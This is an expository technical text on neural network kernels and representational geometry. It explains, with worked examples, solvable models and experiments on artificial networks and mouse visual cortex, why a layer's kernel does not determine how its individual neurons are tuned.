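Most rotations would make such a claim false. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the new tunings are linear combinations of the old ones and can be qualitatively different. Suppose a layer has two units whose tunings on the circle are cos x and cos 2x, so that each responds to one frequency. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives units with the tunings

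(cos x + cos 2x)/√2 and (cos x − cos 2x)/√2.

Each unit now responds to both frequencies. But the products of each unit's activations at x and x′ still sum to cos x cos x′ + cos 2x cos 2x′. A layer in which every neuron responds to a single feature can therefore have the same kernel as a layer in which every neuron is polysemantic. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that the kernel doesn't determine whether a few selective neurons carry the information about a distinction or many neurons share it.

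A kernel does not determine where a feature is because it is a second moment over units. For each pair of inputs, it averages the product of two activations over the units, much as a covariance averages the product of two measurements over people. Populations that differ in other ways can have the same covariances. A rotation generally changes the population of tunings and preserves only its second moments, while a permutation leaves the population unchanged.

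*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that popular measures of similarity between networks, including centered kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis, also give the same value after any rotation. Comparing the tuning of neurons requires a measure that changes under rotations but not under permutations.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) includes a numerical check on a layer of 32 units in networks that learn parity. Permuting or rotating the units at every checkpoint, with the output weights adjusted to compensate, changed the outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁴ and did not change statistics on how the layer's geometry moved during training. Two layers can therefore have the same kernel but different units. Rescaling each unit by a factor between 0.5 and 2 also preserved the outputs, but it changed one of the statistics by 2.4% on average, so networks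 that compute the same function can have different kernels.

### Two codes with four units

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, compare two extreme ways for a layer to represent two classes. Either each class activates a single neuron and all the others stay silent, or each class activates half of the neurons. The two kernels are the same up to an overall factor. Here is a version with four units, with activations chosen to make the factor one:

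| Unit | Code A, class + | Code A, class − | Code B, class + | Code B, class − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | √2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The kernel here is the sum over units of the products of their activations on two inputs, without dividing by four. For two inputs of the same class, the kernel is √2 × √2 = 2 in code A and 1 + 1 = 2 in code B. For inputs of different classes, it is 0 in both codes. The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues are therefore identical. If class + makes up 60% of the data, the function that is constant on class + and zero on class − has eigenvalue 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and its counterpart for class − has eigenvalue 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Learning curves for a linear readout are the same for both codes.

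Higher moments do differ. For class +, the fourth powers of the activations sum to 4 in code A and 2 in code B.

Suppose each code has an output that equals 1 for class +. In code A, unit 1 has an output weight of 1/√2, and in code B, units 1 and 2 have output weights of 1/2 each. These are the smallest weights that work, and their squares add up to 1/2 in both codes. Deleting unit 1 reduces the output to 0 in code A, but only to 0.5 in code B. If the layer had 1,000 units, with half of them active for each class in code B, deleting one active unit would reduce the output to 0 in code A and 0.998 in code B.

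If we delete a direction instead of a unit, the effect is the same in both codes. The direction for class + is the axis of unit 1 in code A and the diagonal between the axes of units 1 and 2 in code B, and deleting it reduces the output to 0 in both. So the kernel determines what this readout loses when we delete the direction for an eigenfunction, but not which units that direction involves.

Both codes can occur in ReLU networks that compute the same function and have the same NTK. The input is a single number, 1 for class + and −1 for class −. For code A, units 1 and 2 have input weights √2 and −√2 and output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, and the other weights are zero. For code B, the four units have input weights 1, 1, −1, −1 and output weights 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2. Both networks compute f(x) = x for every number x. Their NTK, again without the factors of m, is 2.5 x x′ for inputs of the same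 sign and 0 for inputs of opposite sign.

Any ReLU unit can be split in this way into k copies, with its input weights and output weight each divided by √k. Each copy contributes 1/k of the original unit's output and 1/k of its terms in both kernels, so together the copies match the original on every input. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so a penalty on that sum wouldn't favour either version. The kernels therefore don't determine the number of units, even in networks that one can build, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that trained networks do learn codes of both types.

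### Splitting the kernel by layer and by unit

To locate an eigenfunction, we need the individual terms that add up to the kernel. The NTK is a sum over parameters, so it splits into one kernel per layer, each using only the gradients for that layer's weights. With a single hidden layer, it also splits into one term per hidden unit, because both parts of its formula are sums over units. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) gives these sums for a similar network.

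Whether the parts are layers or units, the share of part j in eigenfunction i is

φ_iᵀ K⁽ʲ⁾ φ_i / λ_i,

where K⁽ʲ⁾ is the kernel matrix of part j alone and φ_i is the eigenvector of the full kernel matrix, scaled to length one. Shares are never negative, and they add up to one because φ_iᵀKφ_i = λ_i.

For the hidden-layer kernel, the share of unit j is (h_j·φ_i)²/λ_i, which equals the square of the j-th entry of v_i. It measures the overlap between the unit's tuning and the eigenfunction. In code A, for example, unit 1 has a 100% share in the eigenfunction for class +, and in code B, units 1 and 2 have 50% each. For a layer of the NTK, the share is the sum of the squared entries of v_i that belong to the layer's parameters. Calculating these shares requires the separate terms, but the total kernel contains only their sum.

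We can work out the split by layer for the circle. Take a very wide ReLU network without biases, with random weights from a standard normal distribution and data spread evenly round the circle. Both terms of the NTK then have sines and cosines as eigenfunctions, and the shares are:

| Waves per turn | Share of the output weights | Share of the input weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 67% | 33% |
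| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 4 | 11% | 89% |

In lazy training, these are also the fractions of the learning that happen in each set of weights. The output weights account for half of the change in the single wave, but only about a tenth of the change in the wave of frequency 4. The split by unit is much less informative here because every unit has the same bump-shaped tuning, centred at a different angle, and so has only a tiny share in any wave.

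Layers can differ in less orderly ways after training. Baratin and colleagues calculated a separate tangent kernel for each layer of VGG19 and measured its alignment with the class labels. Alignment exceeded 0.5 in several intermediate layers but was relatively low in the very top layers. They had expected it to increase gradually towards the output and had no intuitive explanation for why it didn't. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* uses layerwise kernels of this kind to attribute features to layers.

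### Why a large share does not show that a unit matters

A unit's share describes how training would change the output, or how strongly the unit's activations follow a pattern. It doesn't determine how deleting the unit would change the output. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's input weights by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 leaves the output unchanged on every input. If we do this to unit 1 in code B, its activation on class + becomes 3, so its share of the hidden-layer kernel's eigenfunction for class + rises to 9/(9 + 1) = 90%, and unit 2's share falls to 10%. Deleting either unit still leaves an output of 0.5.

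*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a network with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function can affect the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The kernel therefore splits into an essential part, from features necessary for the function, and an auxiliary part, from features that are not. The simplest auxiliary feature is a unit with an output weight of zero. Deleting it doesn't change the output, but it can dominate the hidden-layer kernel if its input weights are large enough.

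One example is XOR, which means detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six different solutions with two ReLU units each, which fall into two families. With extra units, two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated kernels, and two networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, as is common with images, the kernel of a wide enough layer can usually get arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference kernel without changing the layer's function. For 100 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

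A preference for small weights removes much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights have no auxiliary features and all have the same kernel, in which each feature's weight matches its contribution to the function. Shares may therefore be a better guide in networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Even then, the penalty allows a unit to be split into copies, so the kernel still doesn't determine how much the network depends on any one unit, and an experimenter has to remove the unit to find out.

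### Which rotations a network can reach

The proof allows any orthogonal matrix, but a layer that applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately can't produce most rotated codes. For example, rotating code A by 45 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2 gives the activations (1, 1) for class + and (−1, 1) for class −, and a ReLU unit can't have an activation of −1. Bordelon and Pehlevan had the same problem with firing rates, so they added a constant to each rotated neuron's rate to keep it from going negative and measured the kernel relative to this baseline.

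Linear networks do have the full freedom to rotate. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a first layer W₁x, which one can rotate to OW₁x if the next layer undoes the rotation:

W₂ O⁻¹ O W₁ x = W₂ W₁ x.

If nonlinear networks could do the same, an individual neuron would not carry much information. But the next layer generally can't undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. Suppose two inputs give a pair of units the weighted sums (1, −1) and (1, −2). The ReLU turns both into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), and the ReLU turns these into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix maps both of those back to (1, 0).

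Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can pass through a nonlinearity, meaning that applying the map before the nonlinearity is equivalent to applying some linear map after it. For ReLU, the only invertible maps that can do this are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each unit. To test the consequences, they took a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, transformed the sums going into one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation.

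Splitting a ReLU unit into copies avoids the obstacle because all the copies are active on the same inputs. When units have different tunings, the proof doesn't show that the choice of axes is arbitrary. Many codes can have the same kernel, but the nonlinearity may still make the individual units a privileged basis.

Additional constraints can even determine the tunings completely. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which non-negative activations guarantee that all the optimal codes for a function contain the same neurons, possibly in a different order. Roughly, the tunings have to differ enough from one another that no rotation preserves optimality. Non-negativity alone is not enough, because codes A and B are both non-negative and reordering the neurons in one does not produce the other. A preference for low total activity would favor code A, where the activations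 on each input add up to 1.41, over code B, where they add up to 2.

### Equal eigenvalues and overlapping features

Sometimes a single eigenfunction has no definite location even if we know every term of the kernel. If the two classes in the four-unit example are equally common, both eigenvalues are 1. The constant function and the function that equals 1 on class + and −1 on class − are then also eigenfunctions, and they fit the kernel as well as the original two. Unit 1 of code A has a 100% share in the eigenfunction for class + but a 50% share in the constant one. Only a unit's total share over all the eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue is well defined.

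Such ties can involve many eigenfunctions. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* considers targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. After strong feature learning, some of the NTK's eigenfunctions are products of a function of these informative directions and a linear function u·x of the others. If the data vary equally in all the uninformative directions, changing u does not change the eigenvalue. With 99 uninformative directions, each such function of the informative directions therefore gives 99 independent eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue, and the kernel does not determine which 99 to choose.

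Eigenfunctions also have to be orthogonal, and many of the concepts that people use are not. The grammatical features that Lin looks for in a language model include "verb" and "past tense", which overlap because past-tense words are verbs. If 20% of words are verbs and 8% are past-tense verbs, the correlation between the two features is 0.59, so they can't both be eigenfunctions.

If a layer has one unit for each of these features, and both tunings are shifted to average zero and scaled to the same size, the eigenfunctions of its kernel are the sum and the difference of the two tunings. Their eigenvalues are in the ratio 1.59 to 0.41, and each unit has a 50% share in both eigenfunctions. A linguist would recognize what each unit responds to, but neither eigenfunction corresponds to a grammatical category.

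## Solvable models: the same kernel with different neurons

Hand-chosen rotations and codes show that many sets of neurons can share a kernel, but they don't show that training produces such sets. Two exactly solvable models fill this gap. One gives the distribution of tunings in wide classifiers after training, and the other describes every possible solution of a two-layer linear network.

### A probability for every set of weights

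van Meegen and Sompolinsky study fully connected classifiers with m units in each hidden layer. Instead of following one training run, van Meegen and Sompolinsky assign a probability, the posterior, to every possible setting Θ of the weights:

P(Θ) ∝ exp(−E(Θ)/T) P₀(Θ).

Here E is the squared error on the n training examples, and P₀ is a Gaussian prior that favours small weights. The temperature T sets how much error a network can have and still be probable. As T approaches zero, only networks that fit the training data keep any probability, and P₀ determines their relative probabilities. A sample from the posterior is like the result of very long training with some noise and a penalty on large weights.

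The output is f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j h_j(x), with 1/m in place of the 1/√m of lazy networks. If the activations were independent of the output weights, the sum would be about √m, and dividing by m would leave an output of only about 1/√m. To fit labels of size one, the activations have to correlate with the output weights, which puts the network in the feature-learning regime. The output weights could also compensate by growing with the number of examples n, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky shrink the prior variance of these weights as n grows, to 1/n in a network with one hidden layer.

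When m and n both go to infinity in a fixed ratio, the posterior becomes a product with one factor per unit. For one hidden layer and one output, the factor is

P(a, z) ∝ P₀(a) P₀(z) exp(a Σ_i t_i σ(z_i)).

This single-neuron posterior gives the probability that a unit has output weight a and receives the weighted sums z_1, …, z_n on the training inputs, so it is a distribution over tunings. The numbers t_i are the same for all units and make the average of a σ(z_i) over the units equal the label y_i. Each unit depends on the others only through these shared numbers, as in the mean-field theories of physics.

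### Linear units and analog codes

If σ leaves its argument unchanged, the distribution is Gaussian. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1 and inputs at right angles to one another, scaled so that the kernel of the raw inputs is the identity matrix. The theory then gives output weights with a variance of one and

z_i = a y_i + noise of variance one.

A unit with an output weight of 0.5 has an average activation of 0.5 on one class and −0.5 on the other. A unit with an output weight of −2 responds four times as strongly, with the opposite sign. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an analog code, in which every unit responds to every class, but with different strengths.

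The hidden-layer kernel is the average of z_i z_j over units. It equals y_i y_j times the average of a², plus one when the two inputs are the same. Other populations of output weights would give this kernel too:

| Output weights across units | Average of a² | Average of a⁴ | Tuning to the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1 | 3 | All units, in varying strengths |
| Half +1, half −1 | 1 | 1 | Two groups with opposite responses |
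| 1% at ±10, the rest 0 | 1 | 100 | A few strongly tuned units |

All three populations also produce the correct output, since the average of the product a z_i is y_i times the average of a². A kernel theory cannot distinguish the rows because it uses only the average of a², which is the same in each. A theory of the single-neuron posterior can predict which row describes a trained network because it describes the whole distribution.

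The first row applies to linear units. Rotating the units and adjusting the output weights to match changes neither the function nor the prior probability, so no particular axes can be more probable under the posterior. In a test with two hidden layers of 200 units and 200 examples, the output weights of individual units kept moving through the whole Gaussian during sampling. In the limit of large m, the kernel stays constant while these weights move.

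### Sigmoidal units and redundant codes

A sigmoidal unit's activation rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Averaging over its tunings gives an output weight a the probability exp(−n E(a)), where

E(a) = a²/2 − (1/n) log⟨exp(a Σ_i t_i σ(z_i))⟩

and the angle brackets denote an average over P₀(z). With many examples, nearly all the probability collects at the lowest points of E. For linear units, the two terms almost cancel and leave E(a) ≈ a²/(2n), which is so flat that a can still take a wide range of values. The sigmoid's saturation removes this cancellation and creates separate minima. The output weights then take only a few distinct values, and large groups of units share each value and respond to the same classes. This is a redundant code.

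Sharing also reduces the prior's penalty on output weights. A sigmoidal activation can't exceed 1, so a fully active unit can contribute more only through a larger output weight a, and the penalty grows as a². Two units with output weight a/2 together contribute as much as one with weight a, with half the total penalty.

van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested the prediction on a toy task with 500 units and 500 examples. The inputs were at right angles to one another, and the three classes, assigned at random, made up 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the data. The network had one output per class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 1/2 for the others. Four codes appeared. Writing 1 for a class that activates the unit and 0 for one that doesn't, they were 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 and, in a small fraction of units, 1-1-1. Units with the code 1-1-0 had positive output weights for the first two classes and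 a negative one for the third.

The codes depended on details that don't affect which class is correct, such as the target for the wrong classes. When this target was 0.1 instead of 0.5, there were six codes, each responding to one or two classes. At 0.3, the codes that responded only to the second or only to the third class had disappeared, and at 0.4 the code that responded only to the first had disappeared too. The network also doesn't use as few codes as possible. The equations for the toy task have solutions with three codes, but the solution with four is far more probable.

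### ReLU units and sparse codes

A ReLU network with one hidden layer had a sparse code for the same three classes, again with 500 units and 500 examples. Three units, one for each class, carried almost all of the class information. The other 497 all had the same output weights and hardly distinguished the classes.

The three units can do this because a ReLU activation has no upper limit. Their activations and output weights each grow as √m, so their product grows as m and cancels the factor 1/m in the output. Deleting one of these units would therefore remove a substantial part of the output, while deleting any other unit would change it by only about 1/m.

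The prior alone doesn't explain the sparsity. Splitting a ReLU unit into copies leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so one large unit and many small copies have the same prior probability. The preference for a few units must then come from how many weight settings lie near each kind of solution. Noisy training can explore these settings. Without noise, gradient descent ended with a less sparse code in every ReLU run. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think local minima are the likely cause, but the equal prior probabilities may contribute. In sigmoidal networks, noiseless training did reach the redundant code, apart from a few deviating units in some runs.

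In a two-class version of the task, the kernels of linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks looked alike, with a block for each class, but they were not identical. With targets of +1 and −1, a linear network's kernel has negative entries between classes, which is impossible when no activation is negative. So networks with very different neurons can have similar kernels, while the populations in the table above have exactly equal ones.

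Limiting energy use can also shape the tuning of individual neurons. In a model from *Convex Efficient Coding*, neurons with non-negative firing rates encode one variable using as little energy as possible. Depending on the variable's distribution, the best code may use an ON neuron for high values and an OFF neuron for low ones. If the variable is never negative and is often exactly zero, keeping firing rates low at zero saves energy, and once the variable's sparsity passes a threshold, the best code has no OFF neuron.

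### Permutation symmetry breaking

Swapping two units along with all their weights changes neither the training error nor the prior. The posterior is therefore symmetric, so before training, every unit has the same chance of ending up with each code. If sampling could move freely between all the solutions, each unit would take on every code in turn.

In the last layer of the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, this didn't happen. The posterior breaks up into separate regions with very improbable weights between them, and a unit that had the code 1-1-0 kept it for the rest of sampling. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The standard example is a magnet, which points in one direction even though the laws governing it favour none. The theory predicts which codes occur and what fraction of units has each, but not which units have which code.

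Lower layers can behave differently. In sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, units in the first layer switched codes during sampling, but reordering the units recovered the original pattern. A description of the whole population therefore remained accurate even when a description of a single unit no longer was. In the corresponding ReLU networks, the codes stayed fixed in both layers.

These codes also specify how individual units are tuned, which neural collapse, a well-known description of trained classifiers, does not. In neural collapse, last-layer activations for inputs of the same class become nearly identical, and the class averages end up equally far apart. Rotating the layer preserves those distances but can change the tuning of individual units.

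### Codes on real images

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained networks on real images, using the first three digits of MNIST, with 100 training images and 100 units per hidden layer. Linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks again developed analog, redundant and sparse codes, respectively. The codes also appeared on test images, except for some images in the sigmoidal network.

A sigmoidal network trained on 100 greyscale images from three CIFAR-10 classes had an equally clear code on those images, but the code disappeared on test images and the predictions were almost random. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 sigmoidal units, trained on all 50,000 images and ten classes, reached 45% accuracy, and its codes generalized to test images to varying degrees. A unit can therefore look perfectly selective for a class on the training set without responding to that class in general.

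It is unclear how common such codes are in ordinary networks. The theory assumes a penalty on output weights that depends on the size of the dataset. Such a penalty seems to be crucial, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky believe it is rare in practice. In all their examples, feature learning reduced the error mainly by making the outputs vary less between samples. The average output was hardly better than that of a model with random features.

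For linear networks, the average output was exactly the same as in the lazy regime, even though the hidden-layer kernel had gained a large term from the labels. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, describe a similar case with the usual 1/√m scaling. The average output is still that of regression with the initial kernel, up to a rescaling, but the input weights have developed correlations that depend on the data. The distance between the two classes' average activations also changes. For CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars, this distance peaks at an intermediate temperature, and randomizing the labels almost removes the peak.

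Feature learning can change the function more than this. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which two-layer networks of finite width abruptly align with the target once there is enough data or little enough noise. The basic version of the theory underestimates how much generalization then improves. The version that matches the learning curves adds a feedback effect in which the network increasingly favours the relevant inputs.

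### Every solution of a linear network

So you can't always infer a network's kernel from its average output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the kernel can still vary in two-layer linear networks, f(x) = W₂W₁x. They describe all the weights that minimize the squared training error, regardless of how training finds them, and divide them into classes by what else they minimize. In the table, X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

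| Solution class | Also minimizes | Hidden-layer kernel on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | \|W₂W₁\|² | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | \|W₁X\|² + \|W₂\|² | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | \|W₁\|² + \|W₂\|² | Unique |

In the general class, a linear layer can be transformed by any invertible matrix Q, not just a rotation, because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. Up to a constant factor, the hidden-layer kernel changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X. The hidden layer can also respond to input directions that are irrelevant to the task, provided that the output weights cancel their effect.

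Least-squares solutions have just as much freedom on the training inputs. Their only extra condition is that the output must be zero for input directions that never occur in the training data.

To show how far this freedom goes, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items in a hierarchy. Each item had a random input vector and 31 outputs, one per node of the hierarchy, so a pea, for example, was labelled as alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights that solved the task and whose hidden activations, plotted as points, outlined an elephant. The resulting kernel was unrelated to the hierarchy.

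Minimum-norm solutions cannot have such kernels. If the network fits its labels exactly, the kernel of a minimum representation-norm solution is the matrix square root of YᵀY, where Y has the labels as columns. It has the same eigenvectors as YᵀY, the kernel of the labels, so in the example it reflects the hierarchy. The kernel of a minimum weight-norm solution also depends on the statistics of the inputs, and the two kernels are the same when the inputs are whitened. But rotating the hidden layer of either kind of solution gives another of the same kind, so minimizing the norm still doesn't determine how individual units are tuned.

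A network that copies its input is small enough to check by hand. It has two hidden units and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹, it computes f(x) = x for any invertible Q. Here are four choices:

| Activations on (1, 0) | Activations on (0, 1) | Kernel: first input with itself, second with itself, first with second | \|W₂W₁\|² | \|W₁\|² + \|W₂\|² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
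| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 4, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 8.5 |

The top two networks are minimum-norm solutions with the same kernel. In one, each unit responds to a single input, and in the other, each unit responds to both inputs. The bottom two compute the same function with different kernels.

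### Which kinds of noise constrain the kernel

Because almost any kernel is possible, Braun and colleagues asked what advantage a kernel that reflects the task might have. Such a kernel doesn't by itself improve generalization, since test error depends only on the product W₂W₁, and the hidden layer can change while that product stays the same. Canatar and Pehlevan's finding that alignment and test accuracy rise together across networks is consistent with this, because training may favour some solutions over others.

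Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't help either. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each input entry raises the average squared error on an example by s²|W₂W₁|², which again depends only on the product. Least-squares solutions minimize this error and allow almost any kernel.

Noise in the weights is different. If Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are small random changes to the two weight matrices, the output changes by approximately

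W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x.

Large output weights amplify the first term, and large hidden activations amplify the second. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest when |W₁X|² + |W₂|² is minimised, which defines a minimum representation-norm solution. In the copying example, noise of equal variance in all the weights adds 1.5 times as much error to the third network as to the first two, and just over twice as much to the fourth. The first two networks are equally robust, so selecting for robustness to noise determines the kernel but doesn't favour units that respond to one input over units that respond to both.

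The solution class also affects comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the solutions of a small regression task, with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units, 2 outputs and 4 examples. The correlation between two networks' kernels fluctuated unpredictably among least-squares solutions, even when both networks computed the same function, but stayed constant among minimum-norm solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start of a walk soon stopped working, although the network's own output on the training inputs had not changed. Neuroscientists observe similar drift in the brain, where the neural response to a stimulus can change while behaviour stays stable.

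### Tests in ReLU networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions of general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights, and its kernel clearly showed the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping every training image's predicted class the same. The outputs could still change, so this demonstrates less than the linear example.

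Braun and colleagues ran a stricter test, using changes that preserve the output on the training data exactly. Starting from networks with eight different initializations, they rescaled ReLU units, duplicated them, and added units with output weights of zero. They also altered the input weights along directions that never occur in the training images.

Such changes can give the network a kernel that no longer reflects the digit classes. With almost no noise, none of the four changes raised the test error. Input noise did more harm than in the original networks only after changes along the unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the rescaled and enlarged networks more than the originals, though duplication was less damaging because the noise partly averages out over copies. These results agree with the linear theory, but the experiment covers only four ways of changing a network, and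 others may behave differently.

### From function to kernel to neurons

If a layer of a linear network has 16 units, as in the elephant example, and its activations span all 16 dimensions, an invertible matrix Q has 256 free entries, none of which affects the function. The kernel depends on Q only through the symmetric matrix QᵀQ, which has 136 free entries, so knowing the function leaves 136 numbers of the kernel undetermined. The remaining 120 degrees of freedom are rotations, which change the tuning of the units but not the kernel.

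The kernel doesn't determine the function either, because changing W₂ can alter the output without affecting the hidden layer. To recover the function from the kernel, one also needs the labels and a rule for fitting the output weights, such as ridge regression.

The two models suggest different ways to reduce this freedom. A preference for small weights or robustness to weight noise can determine the kernel of a linear network, but its units can still be rotated without changing that kernel. In the models of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, the nonlinearity selects a definite set of tunings, leaving open only which unit has which tuning.

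But a nonlinearity doesn't always determine the tunings. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (2026) analyses large recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. As these networks grow, population-level quantities such as the correlation function approach fixed values, while individual weights and single-neuron responses still vary across a large set of solutions.

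## Measurements: whether individual neurons are special

Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights could end up with similar kernels but unrelated units. They could also end up with units that have the same tunings but are in a different order. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams call the first possibility the arbitrary basis hypothesis ("geometry is all you need") and the second the convergent basis hypothesis ("tuning matters"). Geometry here means the distances between a layer's responses to different inputs, which can be computed from the kernel.

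The best argument for geometry starts from what the rest of the system can do with a layer. As shown above, a linear readout learns equally well after any rotation of the layer. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that geometry determines how well an ideal observer of the activity could perform a range of perceptual tasks.

The best evidence that the tuning of individual neurons matters is that similar tuning keeps appearing in different systems. Many neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, and so do many units in the first layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to that layer's 64 filters, the edge detectors mostly disappeared. If the network's axes were arbitrary, the original units should look like the rotated ones.

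### Rotating the mouse visual cortex

Bordelon and Pehlevan used recordings from about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse looking at striped patterns at different angles. The kernel's eigenfunctions were close to sine waves in the angle, with larger eigenvalues for lower frequencies. As the theory predicts, a linear readout needed fewer examples to learn a labelling that changed slowly with the angle than one that changed quickly. Applying a random rotation to the neural responses gave every neuron a new tuning but did not change the kernel or the readout's learning curve.

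The rotation did change how much activity the code needs. Bordelon and Pehlevan gave each rotated neuron the lowest baseline that kept its firing rate from going negative, which minimizes the total activity for that rotation. Even then, the mouse's own code used much less activity than the rotated codes, well outside their distribution. The same was true for responses to natural images and for electrode recordings from another dataset.

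An idealized code shows why selective neurons need less total activity. Suppose 100 neurons each respond to a different one of 100 stimuli with an activity of 1 and otherwise stay silent, so the total activity across all stimuli is 100. After a random rotation, each neuron's responses scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the lowest is typically about −0.25. Adding 0.25 to every response, which is typically about enough to remove the negative values, brings the total to about 2,500. Real neurons respond to many stimuli, so rotating them should increase total activity by much less than this factor of 25.

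The mouse's neurons were more selective than the rotated ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan measured this with lifetime sparseness, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The gap between the real and rotated codes, again measured in standard deviations, grew as they included more neurons.

A search over rotations found codes with the same kernel as the mouse's code and even less activity. The comparison also assumes that responses are noiseless. If each neuron's noise grows with its firing rate, as in a Poisson process, raising the baseline loses information, and the rotated code may no longer support equally good learning.

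These results give a reason for a brain to use some axes rather than others. Testing whether separate systems arrive at the same axes requires a way to compare their units.

### Matching units between networks

Khosla and Williams's soft matching score compares two layers by pairing up their units. Let x_i be the tuning of unit i in one network and y_j that of unit j in the other, measured on the same inputs. The score is

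s(X, Y) = max_P Σ_ij P_ij corr(x_i, y_j),

where P_ij is the amount of matching assigned to units i and j. None of these amounts is negative. Every unit in the first network gets an equal share of the total, and so does every unit in the second. If the layers have the same size, the best P pairs each unit with exactly one partner, and the score is the average correlation within pairs. If the sizes differ, a unit can divide its share among several partners.

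A simpler score would match every unit to its most similar partner, even if several units share the same partner. This makes large layers look similar to everything. For example, if two networks have three units each and no similarity between them, and a third network contains all six tunings, the simpler score matches both small networks perfectly to the large one. The soft matching score between either small network and the large one is only 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

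Khosla and Williams tested the two hypotheses by gradually rotating one network away from its own units. They drew a random rotation Q and applied fractional powers Q^α, with α going from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The score should stay the same on average if the axes are arbitrary, and fall if the two networks have the same units. For example, if both networks have the two units from the earlier example, tuned to cos x and cos 2x, rotating one network by 45 degrees lowers the score from 1 to 0.71.

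The score fell steadily as rotation increased for two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. It also fell when ResNet20 was compared with VGG16, a convolutional network with a different architecture, and when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were compared with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The pattern was the same in early and late layers. The networks' units are more alike than expected by chance but far from identical, which supports a weak form of the convergent basis hypothesis.

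A matching score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the random rotations provide. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) extended soft matching to whole networks and used it to predict the units of one language model from those of another. For Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the real activations. When they paired the layers at random and matched only the units, the correlation was still 0.51.

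Later work extends the rotation result to brains. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed downstream. Some brain data of this kind come from fMRI, which measures voxels, small volumes that each contain many neurons, so a match between voxels is weaker evidence about single neurons than a match between individual units.

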